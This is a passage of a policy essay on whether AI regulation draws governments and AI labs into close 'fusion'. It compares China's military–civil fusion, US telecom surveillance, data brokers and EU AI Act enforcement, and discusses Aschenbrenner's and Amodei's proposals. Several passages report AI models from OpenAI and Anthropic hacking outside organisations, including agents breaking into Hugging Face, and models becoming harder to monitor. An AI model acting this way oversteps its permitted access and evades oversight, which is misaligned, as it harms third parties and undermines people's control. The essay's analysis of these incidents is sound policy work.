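France's argument about catching up is a mild version of a more general one, that a country in a race must not let safety rules slow it down. In the American version, the rival is usually China, which supports its own AI companies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that moving a month faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri finds the idea among both officials and companies, and argues that both gain from it, because companies prefer to avoid oversight and politicians like a simple story.

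The sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are true, and Abiri rejects all of them:

- A lead lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation down. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
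- Going faster makes a country safer. Abiri expects deregulation to help enemies spread disinformation first, then to put biological weapons within more people's reach, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

If Abiri is right on every point, a country should keep its rules even if its rivals drop theirs, because deregulation harms the country that does it. Governments that deregulate are then making a mistake that better evidence could correct. But if rules do slow developers down and speed does bring an advantage, each of two rival governments might gain by deregulating, whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither did. Evidence alone would not solve that problem, and the governments would need an agreement that each could verify.

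The claim about innovation seems the weakest. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges, and a month's delay harms a carmaker less than a frontier developer whose model may be out of date within a year.

Those who value a lead in AI for safety reasons can reasonably reply that a developer six months ahead can spend two months testing a dangerous model and still be first, while one two weeks ahead can't. If the second-place developer is less careful or answers to a hostile government, losing the lead could make everyone less safe. A short lead might also matter more than Abiri allows if AI systems speed up AI research, because the leader could then extend its lead.

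But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses some of the extra time for safety work. A company under pressure from investors may prefer to release the model at once and try to extend its lead. So by this argument, a government that cares about the lead also has reason to require testing, and to protect the lead in ways that don't weaken safety rules, such as guarding models against theft. The argument is strongest against slow rules with little benefit, since a 30-day review would use up a third of a three-month lead.

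Abiri's argument only partly supports the objection. It explains why a state that fears a rival state might not act against its AI companies, but such a state need not depend on any particular company. Officials could sacrifice one developer if they thought the others would win without it. Rivalry leads towards fusion when the government believes that only one or two companies can win for it.

### Signs of a free regulator

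A state can support a national champion and still leave the company's regulator independent, as France did with EDF. Outsiders can look for several signs of whether a regulator is independent.

| Question | The regulator is probably free | The regulator is probably not free |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages the state's shares or subsidies? | A body with no say over enforcement | The department that enforces the rules |
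| Who can remove the regulator's leaders? | Nobody during a fixed term, except for misconduct | The minister who promotes the company |
| How does the government ask for leniency? | It proposes a change in the law, in public | It contacts the regulator privately about a case |
| Why does the company get more time? | The regulator publishes a safety reason | The regulator gives no reason, or cites the company's finances |
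| Who benefits from exemptions? | Any company that meets a general condition | In practice, only the champion |
| What happens after a violation? | The champion faces the same penalties as its rivals | Rivals face penalties and the champion gets a warning |

The last row is the most informative but the slowest to fill in, because someone has to break a rule first. The other signs can appear earlier. For example, Congress could move the Intel shares out of the Commerce Department now, before the department has to make a difficult decision about the company.

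Some signs of a regulator's independence, or lack of it, can mislead. A champion may get fewer penalties because it follows the rules better, and a regulator that wants to prove its independence may be harder on the champion than on other firms. The best comparison is between similar cases, such as two developers that missed the same reporting deadline. With only a handful of frontier developers, there may be few such pairs, so published reasons for individual decisions will often be better evidence.

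## China's military–civil fusion as a comparison

Military–civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and talent. Despite its name, the policy differs from state–industry fusion, which is a condition a government may not reach even after decades of pursuing the policy. Western writers still cite the policy as a model, a warning or a false comparison, so what China has done under it matters.

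### From Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned military suppliers to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the term military–civil fusion in 2007. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that under Xi Jinping, the aim is for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on civilian companies and universities.

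Xi Jinping raised military-civil fusion to a national strategy in 2015. The five-year plan of March 2016 gave it its own section, with the sea, space and cyberspace as priorities. In 2017 the Communist Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director, and the provinces created their own commissions, according to The Diplomat's *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion*.

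The government backed the strategy with money and easier access to contracts. More than 35 investment funds planned to invest over $68.5 billion in related companies, though some may not have raised or spent what they announced. In 2016 the military also broke up the corruption-prone department that had handled weapons research and purchasing. It began posting tenders online and publishing catalogues of the equipment it wanted. By 2022, more than 30 industrial bases offered subsidies and tax breaks to civilian firms that entered the defence business (Liao and Arostegui, 2026, *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?*).

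The term has since nearly vanished from official documents. *National Strategic Integration* (Cheung, 2023) reports that the authorities censored it in 2019 because of foreign criticism. The five-year plan of March 2026 does not mention it. The Wire China (2024) found that listed companies had begun to obscure the name of a state fund that invests in technology with both military and civilian uses. But the Party's charter still listed the strategy after its 2022 revision, and at least one provincial commission was still operating in 2025. A laboratory in Qingdao that develops submarine-hunting technology with the navy simply dropped the phrase from its name.

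Cheung describes a broader successor called national strategic integration, which would join economic, technological and security planning under the Party's leadership. The old commission oversees it, so the policy seems to have continued, but outsiders can see less of it than they could in 2018.

### The Party's other levers over AI companies

Military–civil fusion is meant to get companies to work for the armed forces. The Party also has ways to influence AI companies that never sell anything to the military:

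- Party committees inside companies give the Party a presence among staff and managers. Their effect varies. Research on Chinese corporate governance has found that even state-owned firms don't always follow Party orders, and that those that do often comply only symbolically.
- Small state shareholdings can carry special rights, which is why people call them golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.
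- Model registration gives the internet regulator a say over public AI services. Since 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm.
- Security law imposes broad duties. The National Security Law of 2015, for example, obliges companies and citizens to safeguard national security but does not specify what they must hand over.

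Model registration is the closest of these to frontier AI regulation, but its aims are different. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes the aims of China's AI rules as Party control over information, technological self-sufficiency and content in line with "socialist core values". A regulator could enforce such rules strictly and still overlook a model that is good at hacking.

### Aim and practice

The best-known correction of American beliefs about the policy is *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), which Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They reject four claims: that Xi invented the policy, that it gives China a decisive military advantage, that Chinese law compels companies to take part, and that nearly every Chinese company already does.

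Senior American officials had made the third claim. Vice President Mike Pence said in 2019 that companies in China must share their technology with the military by law, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated this in 2020. The investor Peter Thiel cited an amendment to China's constitution. Kania and Laskai found no such law. The amendment Thiel seems to have meant was to the Party's constitution, which binds only Party members, and it merely lists the policy among several strategies. China's legislature has been working on a law to promote military–civil fusion. A draft has been in circulation since 2018 but was still unpublished in January 2026.

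Kania and Laskai acknowledge that the Party can force a company to hand over a technology the military badly wants, without any law. But coercion works poorly as a routine way to develop complex weapons with thousands of suppliers, so the policy relies more on incentives. In 2019 Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of private high-tech firms did defence work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Most private firms could earn more from civilian customers. Companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences, which excluded many leading technology firms.

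Newer evidence suggests that private companies matter more in military AI. McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the study looked closely at the 338 that won at least two.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Value, where published | Average value |
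|---|---|---|---|
| Non-traditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | Fewer than 764 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Non-traditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report state ownership, made up 243 of the 338 suppliers, or 72 percent. They received about 26 percent of the published contract value, because state-owned firms won the large contracts. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned firms or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

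The 72 percent is the share of repeat military AI suppliers that appear to be private, while the earlier estimate of 2 percent is the share of private high-tech firms that work for the military. The two figures are consistent, because a small minority of a very large private sector could make up most of those suppliers.

McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts, and about a quarter of the notices gave no price. They also relied on companies' own disclosures about their ownership, which can be misleading. Liao and Arostegui describe a tendering company that presented itself as a civilian contractor but belonged to a state defence group. The true private share may therefore be lower than 72 percent. The study also cannot show that military–civil fusion caused the private firms' success, since an army that wanted AI would probably have gone to AI companies anyway.

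The published contracts were worth $535.5 million in total. The Pentagon's four agreements with American frontier developers in 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a ceiling is a spending limit, not the amount spent, and both militaries have secret contracts. But they don't suggest that China's military is much more entangled with AI companies than America's.

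A November 2026 report by two US House committees found that the PLA was using DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training. It also found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of the AI developer Zhipu several times, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many of their models for anyone to download, so the PLA could use those without the companies' help or knowledge. The visits to Zhipu are therefore better evidence of a relationship, although outsiders don't know what the two sides discussed.

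### The action against Ant Group

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. In November 2020 it was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong at a valuation of roughly $310 billion, which would have made it worth more than any of China's four largest state banks (McGregor, 2020, *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*).

In a speech on 24 October, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, accused Chinese bankers of a "pawnshop mentality", according to MERICS's *China's fintech giant Ant Financial reined in by politics*. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and other Ant executives and published draft rules on online microlending, a business that brought in about half of Ant's profits (Caixin Global's *What Blew Up the Ant Group IPO?* (2020)). The Shanghai exchange then suspended Ant's listing two days before trading was due to start.

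Officials went on to reorganise the company, and by April 2021 they had a plan to turn Ant into a financial holding company and stop it from cross-selling financial services to its payment customers. S&P Global (2021) reported that those services brought in more than 60 percent of Ant's revenue. One estimate was that Ant would lose half its value (Elegant, 2021, *What will a restructuring mean for Ant Group's valuation?*).

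Observers disagreed about the motive. Some thought Beijing was humbling a powerful company and its outspoken leader, while others saw long-overdue financial regulation (Jiang, 2020, *Understanding the Financial Picture Behind Ant's IPO Suspension*). The law professor Angela Zhang (2021) offers a third explanation. Power in the Chinese bureaucracy is fragmented, and Zhang argues that its politics made the debacle inevitable, although Ma's speech was unforeseeable. The motive remains unclear because the public record doesn't show who made the decision or whether the speech prompted it.

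On any of these views, the Chinese state was willing to act against one of its most successful companies. This counts against the objection's third premise, that states don't act against companies they depend on, although China may not have depended much on Ant. The regulators clearly had effective power, and they may have been right about the risks of Ant's lending.

But no independent body could make them show that they had acted for that reason. In the American dispute over Anthropic, a judge compared the government's stated reasons with its officials' emails and memos. Ant had no comparable way to find out whether the state was punishing it for a speech, because nobody outside the Party could check the state's power over the company.

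The Ant case therefore fits the objection's fourth premise, about weak outside control, better than the third. But the Party controlled the courts and the press long before there were AI companies, so the case can't show that close ties with industry remove outside control where it already exists.

### Three ways to use the comparison

Some people in Washington think that democracies must match China's policy of military–civil fusion. Foreign Affairs' *Can China's Military Win the Tech War?* reports that American officials have called the policy a "malign agenda", yet some Western policymakers have begun to wonder whether the United States needs its own top-down version. Wu sums up this position as saying that America must become China to beat China. Like the argument for weakening safety rules to stay ahead, it assumes that the rival's system works well.

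China is less cohesive than that assumption implies. Ten state-owned conglomerates still dominate the defence industry, and their executives hold vice-ministerial rank, which often helps them get contracts with vague specifications and flexible deadlines. In October 2025 Beijing abruptly purged nine senior military leaders. Liao and Arostegui do credit the fusion reforms with real gains, including progress on drone swarms and hypersonic weapons. But Chinese planners developed the policy partly by studying the United States, which they regard as the most "fused" country, so an American government that copied it would be adopting a policy based partly on its own country's example.

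A second group fears that democracies are already coming to resemble China. Asia Times points out that the United States and China both increasingly depend on private innovation for military advantage, even as the Pentagon lists Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD as companies that support the PLA. Wu also sees partial convergence in regulation, with technology companies in both countries acting as co-regulators. But buying from private firms is not fusion by itself, so this kind of resemblance is weak evidence about whether either government would act against its suppliers.

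The third position is that the similarity is superficial because American companies can refuse, sue and speak to the press, and legislators can question officials. Kania and Laskai call the rule of law and public accountability the most important ingredient of the American model, and one that China can't copy under its current system. Companies can work with a government more confidently if they can take it to court.

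### The likeness feature by feature

| Feature | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to cooperate | No law that requires companies to join military–civil fusion; broad duties under security laws | No general duty; the Defense Production Act can compel supply |
| Ability to refuse | Companies stall or comply in part, usually quietly | Companies can refuse openly, but the government may retaliate |
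| Ability to sue | Little protection against the Party | Real, with mixed results |
| Transparency | Some contract notices; the strategy itself is now hidden | Courts, leaks and records requests; some programmes are secret |
| Who commands whom | The Party, though state-owned firms influence purchasing | Formally the law; in practice sometimes informal pressure |

China and the United States differ less in companies' legal duty to cooperate than Pence and Pompeo suggested. Chinese security laws are vague enough for officials to read almost anything into them, but the United States can also compel companies, under the Defense Production Act. The larger difference is in what happens after the government makes a demand.

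Chinese companies sometimes resist government demands. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated and then handed the data over on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme. Such resistance protects a company's commercial interests, and it works only as long as officials tolerate it. Anthropic's refusal was public, which let legislators, competitors and voters judge the government's demand. A Chinese lab could object to a military use of its model just as strongly, but the public would probably never hear of it.

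The United States and China are least alike in a company's ability to sue the government, which supports those who call the comparison superficial. Anthropic's lawsuits had mixed results, but the US government had to defend its reasons before judges it could not dismiss.

Their argument is weaker on transparency. Researchers could count thousands of Chinese military AI contracts from public notices, while the American government still withholds its framework for reviewing frontier models. China is still much more secretive overall and publishes almost nothing about how its contractors perform. Outsiders learned that Guangdong province intended to produce a separate fusion plan only because an appendix to another document mentioned it. In the United States, Protect Democracy's lawsuit at least produced an index of the withheld records.

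Who commands whom is the most worrying question for the United States. In November 2026 Nvidia's board unanimously fired the chipmaker's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and ruled out his return. Eleven days later it unanimously reinstated him and said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". President Trump later said he had felt very strongly that Huang should come back, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune.

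Nvidia makes chips and does not train the leading frontier models, and its board may have had other reasons to change its mind. Huang also had to testify before Congress soon afterwards about how restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, outside scrutiny that Ant's regulators never faced. But if the president's wishes decided who runs the company, the state achieved this without issuing an order that a court could review. OpenAI's limits on its new models in June 2026 came about in a similar way.

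The United States comes closest to China when its government puts this kind of informal pressure on companies. A company's rights to refuse and to sue can protect the public, but only if the company is willing to use them, and a board that wants the government's goodwill may decide not to.

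## Whether regulation causes fusion

The US government made its wishes known to Nvidia's board without needing an AI law, and many other ties between states and AI companies also formed without regulation. This is a problem for premise 5, the claim that regulation causes fusion. The main reply to the objection is that governments would move closer to AI companies even if they repealed every AI rule, because they buy models, fear falling behind rival states and find AI useful in almost everything they do.

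Premise 5 could mean that fusion would not happen without regulation, or only that regulation makes fusion more likely. A single clear case of fusion in an unregulated industry would refute the first, stronger claim. The weaker claim is harder to refute but less useful to objectors, because a rule that slightly raises the risk of fusion may still restrain companies more than no rule would.

### What each side predicts

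Strict regulation and usefulness to the state often go together, so many cases fit both explanations. Defence manufacturers, for example, must follow detailed rules and also make weapons the government needs. The two sides disagree about industries that have only one of these features.

| | The state has little use for the product | The state badly wants the product |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict regulation** | Objection: close ties. Reply: distance | Both: close ties |
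| **Light regulation** | Both: distance | Objection: distance. Reply: close ties |

Restaurants belong in the top left. Inspectors visit them year after year and still close dirty kitchens. An objector can fairly answer that checking a kitchen requires no rare expertise, so premise 1 does not apply to restaurants.

American frontier developers belong in the bottom right. They have few binding federal rules to follow, yet the Defense Department and, reportedly, the NSA were using their models before any framework for reviewing them existed. This is what one would expect if the reply is correct. Objectors could say that voluntary testing amounts to regulation, but if every official contact with a company counts as regulation, premise 5 becomes true by definition and no longer gives a legislature any reason to reject a law.

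It is also hard to tell whether regulation causes fusion, because governments tend to regulate important industries, and those are often the ones they want to use. The telephone network is an example.

### Telephone companies after 2001

The best historical case for the objection comes from the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That October, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications without the court warrants the law normally required. The agency needed help from the large telephone companies, whose cables carried the traffic, and several provided it. These companies held federal licences and needed official approval for mergers. A 1994 law also required them to build networks the police could wiretap.

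The state depended heavily on these companies. emptywheel's *Working thread NSA IG report* (2013), a blogger's notes on a leaked report by the NSA's inspector general, quotes the agency's director, Keith Alexander, as saying that if it lost them, "the U.S. SIGINT system would be irrevocably damaged." SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications.

Outside control was weak for years. In December 2003 the NSA's inspector general asked to see the Justice Department's legal opinion on the programme, and the vice president's lawyer refused. In 2008 Congress passed a law that ordered a full review and protected the companies from their customers' lawsuits. The internal watchdogs of the Justice and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies delivered the review nearly eight years after the programme began (Inspectors General of DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009).

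This comes close to fusion. The companies that took part did not challenge the programme, and the government was very unlikely to enforce wiretapping law against them for doing what it had asked.

But Qwest, a telephone company in the western states, worked under the same federal rules and reportedly refused to hand over call records without a warrant. USA Today reported in 2006 that the company was uneasy about whether doing so was legal. Two of the companies the newspaper named as participants disputed its account, so it is still not entirely clear what each company did. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the government had punished the company by withholding contracts. He was fighting insider trading charges at the time, so he had a motive to make the claim. If he was right, the government used its power as a customer, not as a regulator, to pressure Qwest.

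### Internet companies and data brokers

Internet companies such as Apple and Google needed no federal licence to operate, and the 1994 law exempted most of their services. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that these companies check government surveillance even though it relies on their cooperation. They insist on formal procedures, go to court, design products that are harder to spy on, and rally voters and legislators. In 2016, for example, Apple challenged a court order to help the FBI unlock a terrorist's iPhone.

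This looks like what the objection predicts, since the licensed companies complied and the unlicensed ones resisted. But Rozenshtein attributes the resistance to the companies' financial and ideological incentives. Apple and Google had customers worldwide who could leave if they thought the companies worked for American intelligence. Much of the resistance also came after 2013, when leaked documents had publicly embarrassed the companies. The telephone companies were responding to secret requests soon after a terrorist attack, and most of their customers were Americans. So the two groups differed in their customers, publicity and the national mood, as well as in how strictly the government regulated them.

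The internet companies also supplied data. Yahoo fought a surveillance order in a secret court, lost in 2008, and then joined the NSA's PRISM programme, as several of its competitors did. Obeying an order after losing in court is weaker evidence of fusion than helping without a court order, but it shows that light regulation did not keep these companies out of the surveillance system.

Regulation most plausibly made a difference through the 1994 law. A company that has already built wiretapping equipment can cooperate quickly, while one that can't read its customers' messages has a good excuse not to. But the purpose of that law was to give the police access. A rule that makes a developer test its model for dangerous abilities does not give a security agency a permanent way into the model. The comparison with telephone companies would be fair if an AI law required such access.

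Data brokers, which buy and resell personal information, are better evidence for the reply. Chin (2023), writing for CSIS, found that American privacy laws fail to check the brokers' partnerships with government agencies. A book review by AEI, a Washington think tank, describes Locate X, a confidential tool that uses phone location data and came out of a partnership between Venntel and Babel Street. Babel Street's contracts prohibited mentioning the data in court records or using it as evidence. These close, secret ties developed in an industry with little regulation.

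The lack of privacy regulation probably helped create the ties between data brokers and the government. Police who need a warrant to get location records from a phone company can sometimes buy similar data from a broker. A stricter privacy law would have limited what brokers could sell, so the government would have had less reason to protect them.

The strong version of premise 5 therefore looks false. Qwest shows that a regulated company can refuse, and the brokers show that close ties can form with little regulation. Licences may have made the other telephone companies more willing to help, but nobody can observe what those companies would have done in 2001 without licences.

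### How the EU negotiated its code of practice

Frontier AI offers a more direct comparison, because the EU imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models while the US federal government relies on voluntary terms. If regulation caused fusion, EU officials should be closer to the labs than American officials are.

Of the EU evidence, the history of the code of practice best suits the objectors' case. The code is a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The AI Office first planned to draft it in private but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Thirteen independent experts then led the drafting. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

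The participants did not have equal access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, found that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and could react only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when there was time only for minor changes.

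The companies also got some of the changes they wanted. Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. Drafters also softened several copyright duties from firm requirements to "reasonable efforts". *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

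Corporate Europe Observatory also criticised the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting for having ties to model developers. One consultancy, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. The consultants mostly organised meetings, though they also summarised written comments for the drafters. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

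This is fairly good evidence of regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the companies' aims are on record and the text moved towards those aims. It is less clear how far the final code departed from the public interest. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, said that developers "obtained important concessions" but that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

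The Commission also depended somewhat on companies to sign the code, because it was voluntary. One civil society representative told the investigators, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke." The Commission did not need Google's consent to enforce a binding duty. Companies therefore had the most leverage in the voluntary part of the process, which resembled American policy.

The regulation did give companies one incentive to stay close to regulators. According to Lawfare, the Commission's guidelines promise more trust to companies that sign the code, while those that don't, such as Meta, will get more requests for information. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would not accuse signatories of violating the Act if they had not fully implemented the code. Rewarding companies for signing makes sense if signatories take more precautions, but it could also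 teach them that good relations with regulators bring lighter scrutiny.

The US government sided with the developers, and its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code (Euronews, 2025). A government with few AI rules of its own was defending its companies against a foreign regulator, and the reply can explain this more easily than premise 5 can.

### What the EU AI Office has done so far

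The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so its record is short.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | First formal requests for information, on subjects such as security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman publicly warns developers that it can recall models |
| By mid-October | Formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that hacked outside organisations |
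| Early December | The Commission is assessing both companies' replies; Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open in December or January |

In the unusually blunt September warning, the spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so that contact did not prevent a public rebuke.

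The requests about the hacking incidents are more informative. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and used its new powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

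Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, described supervision before August as "very cooperative". In July the office had no power to demand information about the OpenAI incident, and Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business site Yicai. The office became more demanding once it had legal powers. Premise 5 predicts the opposite, although the incidents themselves would have made any regulator more suspicious.

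Some of the evidence points the other way. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, a certification company's summary of a Euractiv story, indicates that some developers received no request in August because they had already been in close dialogue with the office. They may already have answered the questions. But if such companies still receive no formal requests after something goes wrong, the dialogue will have begun to protect them.

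So far the Commission has only asked questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that legal experts doubt whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the models were in testing. If the Commission drops the matter, a weak legal case will be at least as likely an explanation as dependence on the companies. Lack of staff would be another possible explanation, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

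According to Lawfare, if a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them legally binding and declare that no further action is needed. Such a settlement could restrain the company or just avoid a conflict, depending on what the company promises and whether anyone checks that it keeps those promises.

### Foreign companies and too few cases

The main weakness of the comparison is that the EU mostly regulates foreign companies. Fining OpenAI would not hurt a European national champion. The EU also has no army or intelligence agency of its own that would lose access to a model it favours. But the usefulness of AI models is starting to create ties between government and industry in Europe too. Anthropic has offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

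The Commission's distance from the American labs may therefore have little to do with how it regulates them. Regulation could even be bringing them closer, with the difference in nationality outweighing that effect. Earlier enforcement doesn't settle this, because the Commission opened early cases under its law on online platforms against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, all foreign companies.

Comparing the AI Office before and after August avoids this problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic were foreign in both periods. That makes it better evidence than the comparison with Washington. But it covers only four months, and the objection concerns ties that deepen over many years, like those Boeing and the FAA developed over decades.

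Mistral would be a better test, because France has already treated it as a national champion. If Mistral and an American lab failed to report similar incidents and the AI Office pursued both equally hard, nationality would look less important. If the office spared Mistral, that would show favouritism towards a national champion, which could exist with or without an AI law. To blame regulation, an objector would have to show that the office became more lenient as its dealings with a company grew closer, whatever the company's nationality.

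There are also too few cases for a useful statistical comparison. With one regulated jurisdiction and one unregulated one, and fusion in only one of them, the pattern the objection predicts would appear by chance half the time. With three of each and fusion in exactly three, all three would be regulated by chance only one time in 20. But fewer than six governments have comparable frontier companies, and those governments influence one another. Details of individual decisions, such as who asked for leniency and what reason officials gave, will therefore be more useful than counting countries.

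## Whether AI safety needs close ties between state and labs

Governments and AI companies can grow close without any regulation, but keeping AI safe might also require them to work closely together. A country would then have to choose between dangerous models and a government reluctant to act against the companies that make them. How hard this choice is depends on how close the ties have to be.

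### The case for integration

People who think that safety requires close ties point to four things that a company can't do alone:

- Defend itself against other states. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company may be able to keep criminals out, but probably not a foreign intelligence service that is determined to get in.
- Test models with classified knowledge of weapons.
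- Stop every company at once. A lab that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival.
- Respond to an emergency within hours, with the authority to make others comply.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build AI at and beyond human level. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought this could happen without nationalisation, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the labs and cloud companies, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing.

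Aschenbrenner thought security alone almost justified a government AI project. Keeping Chinese intelligence away from the model weights would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of data centres. He also thought that no chief executive should control what could become the most powerful weapon in the world, because governments at least have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders.

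The essay's argument about speed is the most direct challenge to regulation. Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he expected a year in which the situation would change every week. In one of his examples, safety tests give ambiguous warnings about the next model, and a three-month delay would help to settle them. Then intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Whoever decides whether to delay would need both the test results and the intelligence, but a lab would not normally see the intelligence, and an ordinary regulator might see neither in time.

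*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claimed that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. It also acknowledged that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. If every lab has been penetrated, merging the labs could bring all the spies into one project unless vetting caught them.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's dates haven't passed, so the forecast could still come true. The labs remain separate private companies. The Cairo Review wrote in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation but that a soft version was already underway. It expects the labs to end up much like defence contractors, which is close to one of the forms Aschenbrenner had in mind.

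In *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’*, Leicht doubted that the government would respond decisively at the relevant time. The sudden June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models suggest that it can at least respond quickly. But according to the Cairo Review, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision together. Afterwards, it was still unclear who had authority to restrict a model.

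The Cairo Review article also lists events that could push Washington towards taking control, such as officials learning too late about a major training run. Early reporting might therefore make nationalisation less likely, although the article describes reporting as the first stage towards it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the reports reassure or alarm officials.

### Slowing the labs down instead

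Aschenbrenner wanted a government that could keep up with the labs. The alternative is to slow the labs down. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that safety work could keep pace. A slowdown would also give a regulator more time. Amodei's two main reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

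Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.
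- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger model would have to wait before helping to improve future models.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

The government could block a release, or a company's internal training and use of a model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure, which Amodei wants to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Under this plan, officials could refuse a training run but would not decide what a lab builds, whereas in Aschenbrenner's project they probably would.

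Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. His plan would protect the American lead with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres and better protection of model weights. The first two require only loose ties between the government and the labs, because the government can enforce them against chip sellers and data centre operators.

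In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay by asking who should set the pace, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. A company in the lead has an interest in a slowdown that applies to everyone. Amodei partly answers this in his November essay by arguing that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone when a single company's defection could endanger the public. Anthropic already requires a 14-day wait before its new models can do research on improving later ones. But its commercial interest is still a good reason for someone else to decide how long the wait is.

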